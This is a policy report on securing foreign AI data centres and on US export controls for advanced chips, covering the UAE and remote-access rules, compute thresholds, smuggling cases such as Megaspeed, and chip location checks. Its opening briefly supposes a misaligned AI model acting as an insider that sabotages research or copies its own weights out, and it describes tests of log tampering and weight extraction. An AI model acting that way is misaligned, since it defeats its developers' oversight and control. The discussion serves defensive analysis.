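AI also makes ordinary insiders more dangerous. A cleaner or cooling engineer with no knowledge of computer security could once do little beyond physical damage. If an AI system can do the expert work, a recruited insider may only need to give it access. RAND's list of attacks already includes those on networks with no outside connection.

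The models may also become insiders. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised model, or a misaligned one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Many of the same barriers would work against it, but two-person rules and staff vetting would have to extend to software that administers the site.

A full "air gap", with no outside connection, would protect better against remote attackers, but a site that sells AI services to the public cannot cut itself off entirely. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to the same degree. The prototype is encouraging, though it suggests that even a leading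 developer is still learning how to work this way.

AI also helps defenders, as OpenAI's investigation of the recorder illustrates. Anthropic's goal is that by January 2027, AI will examine central records of all its critical development work for suspicious behaviour by people or models. A similar system could monitor a foreign site, as long as local administrators could not edit the records before they left the country.

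### What an independent test would have to show

In a useful test, neither the operator nor the host would choose the testers. G42 has had US defence contractors look for gaps, but it chose and paid them itself. RAND recommends that a site at SL3 give an elite outside team access to its design and code and have the team test insider threats. At SL4, it also recommends repeated attempts to extract the weights.

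At a foreign site, the testers would need the badges and passwords of each group of workers in turn. They would also have to act as two colluding local colleagues, because a host could recruit both. To test chip security, they would try to remove a server and see whether anyone outside the country noticed before it could leave the campus. To test integrity, they would replace a model, alter the logs, and see whether the owner's staff outside the country detected the change without help from the site.

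The weights would need the strictest test. The operator could load a worthless decoy the same size as a real model, and testers would try to obtain a readable copy. The testers should have physical possession of a machine and plenty of time, since a host could have both. Discovering the theft of the weights three weeks later would count as a failure, though that delay might be acceptable for a missing server.

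The test would also have to run at full size and again after each major expansion. If the decoy got out but the chips and logs stayed secure, the site could still suit older or openly published models, but not a developer's best one.

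## Export rules for foreign data centres and their remote customers

No US export rule requires a data centre in Abu Dhabi to pass a test like this. As of December 2026, whether a foreign site can receive American chips depends mainly on where it is and which company is buying them. A new rule also limits how much computing a site can supply to Chinese companies. An operator has to meet security standards only if a licence or special approval requires it.

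Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but American law covers them through the "foreign direct product rule", which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This rule still applies worldwide for advanced chips, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From buying chips to renting them

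The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese company could get around this by having chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to such sales. The requirement covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

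The 2023 rule did not cover renting. BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power through a cloud was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent hardware that a Singaporean data centre had bought.

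In 2024 BIS tried to tie chip exports to the security of the data centres receiving them. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a programme for data centres in countries where chips needed a licence. An operator that took certain security measures and met other criteria could become a "validated end user". Suppliers could then ship chips to it under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each order. The programme took effect on 2 October and demanded high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The operator had to put these security measures in place before the chips arrived.

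The Biden administration went much further in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for countries and companies that the US government trusted. It also updated the validated end user programme and introduced the first export control on model weights, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

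That led some exporters to ask whether the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips still applied to Chinese buyers abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into its new worldwide one, which BIS was not enforcing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that the 2023 requirement still applied. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term.

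In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a "presumption of denial" for exports to Chinese buyers outside China, meaning that BIS would normally refuse them a licence. By the middle of the year, a Chinese company had almost no lawful way to own a thousand H100s in Singapore, but it could rent them from a local company without a licence.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, the US list of favoured partners, on 10 July. BIS gave as its reasons the two countries' military ties, their 2025 agreement on AI, and the UAE's own export control system, and noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country. It expected the change to cut licence applications by about 50 a year.

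Some press reports said that advanced chips no longer needed a licence for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects this impression. Most countries in A:5 can receive AI chips freely, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only certain recipients:

- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42
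- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with all their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide each request, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" along with US interests. Companies owned by the UAE state do not count as government agencies, so they need their own approval. BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications for one of them, the investment firm MGX.

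Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to confirm that the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. This could matter on the Abu Dhabi campus, where several companies share the work. The exemption covers every subsidiary of the American companies, but only one subsidiary of G42 besides Core42. Khazna, which runs G42's buildings, is not on the list. If Khazna took delivery of the chips and operated them itself, the supplier might need a licence. A customer who only rents computing probably does not count as an end user, given BIS's long-standing view of cloud services.

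The exemption also removes the security conditions that the US government had attached to licences. If G42 relaxed a control that only a licence had required, it would not breach an export licence for its new chips.

The July rule also differs from the 2024 validated end user programme in that it approves companies, rather than operators of data centres with particular security measures. The list's address column is blank for G42 and Core42, and according to a note, addresses are there to help exporters identify the companies. An approved company can apparently put chips in a new building without showing BIS that the building is secure.

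### When does G42 become an American company?

Approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, they will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Approvals for the American companies on the list have no expiry date.

The expiry date gives Washington more leverage over G42 than over the other companies, because BIS can let G42's approval lapse but would have to amend the rule to restore licensing for Microsoft's chips in the UAE. A lapse would not affect chips that had already arrived, so G42 has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April.

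BIS does not explain what would make G42 an American company. Emirati officials reportedly promised majority American ownership, but a company can have American shareholders while its headquarters, managers and engineers stay in Abu Dhabi. Moving the legal headquarters to Delaware would probably do more to bring the company under the jurisdiction of US courts. Neither change would necessarily replace any of the site's administrators or make it harder for the Emirati security services to recruit one.

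American ownership helps somewhat with enforcement, because US officials can fine the parent company, prosecute its executives and demand records from its head office. These powers help most when the company itself is at fault, for instance if its sales team ignores signs that a customer is barred. They help less if someone at the site is secretly working against the company.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

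In November 2026 the US government restricted large-scale renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it, until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

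The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will give "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In practice, this mainly means Chinese companies. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is less strict than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad.

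The new rule is aimed at data centres outside China, in countries such as the UAE or Malaysia, that have Chinese customers. The location of the data centre does not matter. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres in countries under arms embargoes. A rule limited to those countries would not serve this purpose, because chip exports to China already needed licences.

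BIS still controls the movement and use of the hardware, and has not declared that renting a chip is an export. The new rule makes large-scale renting by Chinese customers a use that needs permission. According to Wiley, the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. It apparently does not apply to data centres in the United States, because delivering a chip from California to Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent that chip without triggering the new requirement.

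### What the sender has to know

Suppose Microsoft orders 5,000 GB300s for a data hall in Abu Dhabi. Because Microsoft is on the July list, the supplier needs no licence to ship the chips. But if Microsoft has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker, and the supplier knows this, the November rule requires a licence.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. So a supplier could not protect itself by declining to ask who Microsoft's customers were. BIS expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

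A well-disguised customer could still go undetected under this standard. If Microsoft checked the subsidiary carefully and found no Chinese parent, it would have no "knowledge" and would not need a licence.

The November rule also applies if the Chinese customer appears only after the chips have arrived. If Microsoft first used all 5,000 chips for Emirati hospitals and then wanted to rent 1,000 to the Chinese subsidiary, it would need a licence first. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. An operator that bought used chips from another data centre would therefore need a licence for the same rental.

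Assembling the chips into foreign products does not necessarily avoid US controls either. Export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The November rule removes this "de minimis" exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. In that case, a server that a Malaysian company builds around American chips stays under US control.

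### Existing Chinese customers

Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. BIS applies this deadline to data centres that want to keep providing the service, although Johnson reports that it is for companies with pending or continuing chip sales.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is unusual, since a company that breaks an export rule normally faces a penalty for the violation itself. The wording may reflect a weak legal position on the government's part. Many operators bought their chips lawfully and signed up Chinese customers while BIS's published view was that cloud services were not exports. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether those earlier arrangements were legal.

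As with host states, the threat to withhold new chips should work best on an operator that wants to grow. An operator that already has all the chips it needs could keep its Chinese customer until the chips wore out.

The deadline also leaves a long gap in the UAE. If Just Security is right that the limits on Chinese remote use ended with the licences in July, an operator on the July list could have signed up a large Chinese customer in August and served it without a licence for about six months, until mid-February.

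### How much computing is significant?

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip can work with several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips.

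A GB300 rack has 72 chips, and each can perform about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 60,000 per chip, so about 200 chips, or just under three racks, reach the threshold. Using the chip's 8-bit speed instead would give a TPP of about 40,000, and reaching the threshold would take about 300 chips, or just over four racks.

The next table compares these quantities with a 100-megawatt site, the size of Khazna's data centre in Ajman. Its figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per GB300, including a share of the power for cooling and networks.

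| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | 760 | 200 |
| Power for that many chips | 1.1 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| Chips in a 100-megawatt site | About 71,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the site at the threshold | 1.1% | 0.4% |

A Chinese company can therefore rent only a tiny part of a modern site before the operator needs a licence. In the example above, the phone maker's 1,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 60 million, five times the threshold. If it rented 150, their combined TPP would be 9 million, which is below the threshold.

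The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once and doesn't limit how long they can use it. A customer with 750 H100s for a year gets as much computing as one with 9,000 H100s for a month. The first customer could therefore train a fairly capable model, but training would take much longer. The threshold is also fixed, so as chips improve, customers will reach it with fewer of them.

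Spreading the work over several sites might not avoid the rule, because BIS counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Abu Dhabi and 400 in Ajman. Each group has a TPP of about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The operator would need a licence if the two sites worked as one system, but perhaps not if they were separate.

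The customer could still rent from several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. But it could use them for work that divides easily, such as running a finished model for many users or producing data to train another one.

It is less clear whether an operator has to add together the computing it supplies to different customers. BIS defines the threshold by the computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s at one site, their combined TPP would be 15.8 million. Counted separately, each would be far below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments on the rule.

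The rules exempt commercial recommendation systems of any size, so Chinese companies can rent chips to choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than other AI systems. But a chip that selects videos can usually also train a language model, and an operator may not be able to see a customer's code. To rely on the exemption for a large Chinese social media company, the operator would need a way to check that the chips kept doing the permitted work.

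### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as someone reports the shipments. According to Stan, the American companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which could be the supplier.

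The table shows how these rules apply to different recipients, assuming none of them plans to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

| Recipient of the chips | Licence for the shipment? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | No | Its name on the July list |
| G42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 | Its name on the July list |
| An unlisted company in the UAE | Yes | The country |
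| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The country |
| A local company in Malaysia | Yes | The country |
| An American company in Malaysia | No, with reports | Its headquarters |
| A local company in France | No | The country |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in any of these countries | Yes | Its parent's headquarters |

In Malaysia, US law thus relies heavily on the operator's nationality, and in the UAE on which company the operator is. This makes enforcement easier and saves BIS from examining every shipment to an American cloud company's many foreign sites. But an American company in Malaysia can hire the same local technicians and lease halls from the same landlords as its Malaysian competitors, and the exemption does not require it to have better security than they do.

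The two rules also define an American company differently. In the five countries, the definition depends on where the company is headquartered. If G42 satisfied the July rule through American shareholders but kept its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, it could remain exempt in the UAE but still need a licence to receive chips in Malaysia.

For large Chinese customers, however, the November rule applies regardless of the operator's nationality. Amazon can receive chips in Singapore without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company there. G42 and a small Malaysian cloud company face the same requirement.

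BIS also wants other governments to help. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in the US export control system. The UAE could therefore lose some of the benefits of its A:5 status if it ignored violations on its territory. Such threats are probably most credible against countries that matter little to Washington, whereas the UAE is a military partner and a large investor in American companies. BIS cited both facts in July when it relaxed the rules.

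### What the November rule restores in the UAE

Critics of the July exemption had warned that it removed the limits on Chinese remote use. The November rule restores some of those limits. When BIS approved G42 and the American companies in the July rule, it noted that approval did not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which concern dangerous uses and users of American goods. BIS put the November rule in the same part, as section 744.24. A company on the July list can therefore receive chips without a licence for most purposes, but not for large-scale use by a Chinese customer.

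The rule is probably clearer than the old licence conditions, which the government did not publish. Every operator can now see the same threshold, and an American company cannot use a looser licence to win Chinese customers from G42. This partly addresses a G42 executive's complaint to CSIS that strict controls were driving customers to competitors.

In other ways the protection is weaker than under a strict licence. Chinese customers can use up to 12 million TPP without permission, and more for recommendation systems. The government also learns about a customer only if the operator recognises it as Chinese and applies for permission. A licence for G42's chips could have required regular inspections and customer records whether or not G42 suspected a problem.

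The November rule also does little to protect a site physically. It would not require G42 to screen its cooling engineers, keep two people in the room with a server, or report a break-in. BIS could attach such conditions to a licence to serve Chinese customers, but an operator with no large Chinese customers would not need that licence. The site with the most sensitive American models might therefore face the fewest conditions.

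Validated end user status could fill part of this gap, because it ties access to chips to security at the site. The November rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had changed the programme, so the 2024 version of the programme has presumably survived. G42 and the American companies on the July list have little reason to apply, since they can already receive chips in the UAE without it. Humain in Saudi Arabia or a local operator in Malaysia would have more reason to apply, because they would otherwise need a licence for each shipment.

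The November rule deleted 4E091, the export category that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. BIS had never enforced it, so the deletion changes little in practice, but no standing rule now specifically requires an American developer to get a licence before putting its best model on a server in Abu Dhabi. The US government can still intervene in individual cases, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

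Even an enforced licence requirement would have controlled only where developers chose to send their weights, so an administrator could still have copied them in secret. To guard against this, the government would have had to make strong security at the site a condition of the developer's licence. Without such a condition, the developer and the companies that host its model decide how well to protect it in Abu Dhabi.

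## Whether violations are detected and punished

Export rules only work if someone notices a violation and is willing to act on it. Once chips are at a foreign site, the operator, its suppliers and the host government are best placed to notice, but each may have reasons to keep quiet. The US government has legal authority over the chips, but it usually needs the host government's help to enter the building or obtain local records.

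### When chips leave the building

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H100s, says they are for its own data centre, and plans to sell them to a buyer in Shenzhen. Unlike theft by staff, this scheme involves the managers, so the company's own guards and inventory checks don't protect against it.

Sellers have the first chance to notice a violation. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, which could ask whether a customer has a building large enough for the order. They also record the order, the serial numbers and the stated user, and US investigators can demand these records from American companies without asking a foreign government.

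The 1,000 H100s should draw about 1.4 megawatts, so if the site's electricity meter shows almost no power use after delivery, the chips probably aren't running there. But the meter readings, lease and gate logs are all in Malaysia, and the Malaysian authorities would normally have to obtain them.

The chips then have to cross a border, where the customs declaration may describe them as something else. Host governments can punish diversion under their own laws. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved servers worth about $390 million. Once the chips are in China, the US government cannot obtain the remaining records.

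American prosecutors have won convictions when part of a scheme was in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in payments came from China. The businessman faced up to ten years in prison. The authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation.

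At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would buy 5,300 to 6,400 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A large and successful prosecution therefore covered only about 4% of the middle estimate for one year. US agents would also have had more difficulty seizing the goods and making arrests if the scheme had been run entirely from Malaysia.

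Even a site visit may not reveal that chips are missing. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers for inspectors and moved serial-number labels onto the dummies. If so, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would not have noticed that the real servers were gone. Switching the machines on and requesting a cryptographic signature from each chip would have been a much better test.

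### When a barred customer rents chips

When a customer rents chips, none go missing from the inventory. Suppose a Chinese AI developer sets up a company in Singapore, hides its ownership behind a local director, and rents 1,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi. The table shows this scheme from start to finish.

| Step | Who could notice | Records | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell company registers | The registry and the agent who sets the company up | Directors, shareholders, declared owners | Singapore |
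| It signs a rental contract | The operator's sales and compliance staff | Customer checks, contract | The UAE; also the United States if the operator is American |
| It pays | The banks on both sides | Source of the money | The banks' home governments; also the United States if a US bank handles the payment |
| Its engineers log in | The operator and network companies | Accounts, network addresses, times | The same governments as for the contract, plus those of the network companies |
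| It runs a large job | The operator | Chips used, hours, power | The same governments as for the contract |

Each record can look normal by itself. The engineers in Shanghai can connect through a server in Singapore, so the operator sees a Singaporean address. Detecting the scheme requires comparing the company's ownership, finances and logins, and no single party in the table has all three records. Dollar payments can expose the customer, because they often pass through American banks, which must report suspicious transfers.

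The operator could check the customer more closely, but it would risk losing about $35 million a year in rent, assuming $4 an hour for each chip. The November rule discourages deliberate ignorance, but officials could enforce it only if they found out that the customer was Chinese.

Before that rule, many Chinese companies did not need to hide their use of AI chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system for about $100 million and placed them in a Jakarta data centre for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The racks held 2,304 chips, 72 in each. Lawyers told the newspaper that such arrangements were legal as long as the customer was not helping the Chinese military or its weapons programmes.

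A GB200's TPP is about 40,000 per chip, which gives the Jakarta cluster a total of about 92 million, almost eight times the November rule's threshold. If INF Tech is still using all of it, Indosat will need a licence by 17 February 2027. Any agency that asked could easily have detected this arrangement, because the Chinese customer was not disguised.

### The Megaspeed case

The largest known investigation involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with offices in Johor, Malaysia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) summarises reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed also reportedly arranged nearly $12 billion in orders of top-end chips for Chinese companies. Politico reported accusations that Megaspeed had used subsidiaries to arrange shipments of hundreds of thousands of processors into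 China.

These figures may not describe the same chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, $4 billion would buy about 133,000 chips, and $12 billion would buy 400,000. The accusation about hundreds of thousands of chips therefore seems to depend on orders as well as the reported purchases. "Destined for Chinese companies" is also ambiguous, because a Chinese company might lawfully have rented the chips in Malaysia, whereas shipping them to China without a licence would have been illegal.

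Megaspeed denies the allegations. It says press claims are "not supported by verifiable evidence" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). No public record establishes that the company sent chips to China.

The investigation is better documented. The Commerce and Justice departments published parts of its history in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The table combines that statement with later official announcements and press reports.

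| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Official statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials carry out a check | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the Commerce agents | Press report citing officials |
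| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work and the Justice Department takes over | Press report; officials confirm that Justice now leads |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce moves to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List | Official announcement |

Detection came fairly early in this case. The US government was suspicious in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. But 17 months passed between the check in Singapore and the blacklisting.

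The reason for the delay is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times account based largely on unnamed sources. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel told the agents that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official responsible for export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who reportedly told them to handle the case according to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause the investigation.

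That sequence does not prove that Nvidia stopped the investigation. A criminal inquiry can be more serious than an administrative one, and prosecutors often want other agencies to hold off. But a criminal inquiry takes time, and Commerce could have blacklisted Megaspeed without waiting for a conviction. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four parts of the government, including the Treasury and the State Department, had for months supported blacklisting the company.

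Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less evidence than proving a case in court. BIS based the Megaspeed listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The seven listed companies, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. As of 1 December, prosecutors had announced no charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

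The case also led to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November 2026, after he acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Some US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's authorities investigated and released her, finding no basis for further prosecution.

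Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, the day Commerce announced the blacklisting. President Trump, who had called for Huang's return, cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia's internal review of its compliance with export controls continues. Prosecutors have subpoenaed the company in criminal smuggling cases, but as a witness, not the focus (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's resignation is therefore not evidence that Nvidia knowingly helped anyone smuggle chips.

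For other host countries, information sharing between the host government and Washington may matter more. Singapore's prime minister said his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want smugglers to use it as a conduit (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. It asked Washington for information, but the prime minister said "not all of it was forthcoming". In November the two governments were still trying to find out who had ultimately used the chips.

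The United States and Singapore needed each other's help to trace the chips, because the United States had Nvidia's sales records and Singapore could question people and seize documents on its own territory. A similar investigation in Abu Dhabi would be harder if the suspect were G42, because Washington would be relying on a government to investigate a company chaired by that government's own national security adviser.

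### BIS's reach abroad

BIS enforces controls on many goods besides AI chips, including aircraft parts, machine tools and ordinary electronics bound for Russia or Iran. Congress gave the bureau about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million a year earlier. This budget has to cover licensing and rule-making as well as enforcement, and it is less than 1% of the planned cost of Stargate UAE.

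BIS has about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, including the one in the UAE. The Center for a New American Security found in 2025 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that a buyer exists and is using the goods as promised. It reported about 1,500 checks on all types of goods in fiscal year 2023. Export control officers carry out many, and agents from the United States and embassy staff do others.

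Richardson and colleagues list 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Visiting each one once a year would use about half of each year's checks, or about 65 visits for each of a dozen officers. The list includes some planned sites but omits the new Gulf campuses, where properly counting tens of thousands of chips could take a team several days.

Annual inspections would also leave plenty of time for a violation. If smugglers removed chips at a random point between two inspections, six months would pass on average before the next one. A barred customer could finish a training run on the installed chips in that time, and the inspector would still find every chip in its rack.

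US officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent to inspect. Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can place the buyer on the Unverified List, which restricts its access to US goods. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the buyer to the Entity List. This threat gives a government that wants more chips a reason to cooperate, but the buyer could move its chips elsewhere during those four months.

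BIS can save effort by choosing its targets well. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed because its monitoring had found suspicious activity, without inspecting every data centre in Southeast Asia. Investigators can use sales records, shipping data and bank reports to decide which sites to visit. These sources are less useful at a large, legitimate campus, where an order for 10,000 more chips looks normal and one barred customer's payments are hard to pick out among hundreds of others.

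### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could replace some of these visits. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

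A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip's distance is at most half the delay multiplied by that speed. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 5 ÷ 2 × 200 = 500 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

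A smuggler might speed up the signal with a radio link, which can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 kilometres, and a reply from Beijing would still take at least 40 milliseconds. An ordinary computer left in Abu Dhabi could not answer in the chip's place, because it would not have the key. It would have to forward the random number to China and wait for the chip's reply.

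Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server gives only the chip's maximum distance from that server. A 500-kilometre radius around Abu Dhabi includes part of Iran, so narrowing the area would take several servers. The servers must also be close to the chips. If the only trusted server were in Frankfurt and a reply from Abu Dhabi took 100 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 10,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, an area that includes all of China.

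Network congestion can make a chip that has not been moved look farther away than it is, so one slow reply does not prove smuggling. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no reply, so the owner knows that something is wrong but not where the chip is. Anyone who managed to extract a chip's key could install it in a decoy near the server. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would probably be expensive, but a state might consider it worthwhile.

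Location verification cannot show who is using a chip, which is a more basic limit at sites with remote customers. All 2,304 chips in Jakarta could have passed hourly location checks while a Shanghai company used them. G42's planned common operating picture is meant to add information about users, but that information depends on the operator's own customer records.

Nvidia has already built a tool of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as optional software, first for Blackwell chips. Optional software is of little use against smugglers, since a company that plans to resell its chips will not install it. Making the tool compulsory seems technically possible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, has said that Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny.

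Nvidia has resisted government demands for stronger controls inside its chips. In August 2025 it argued that built-in "kill switches" and backdoors would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected tracking features in a chip made for the Chinese market. A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch, but foreign buyers may doubt that the US government would stop at location checks.

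### Bills on chip security and remote access

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. This reporting duty could help even where the technology failed, because a server maker could no longer ignore a repair request from the wrong country.

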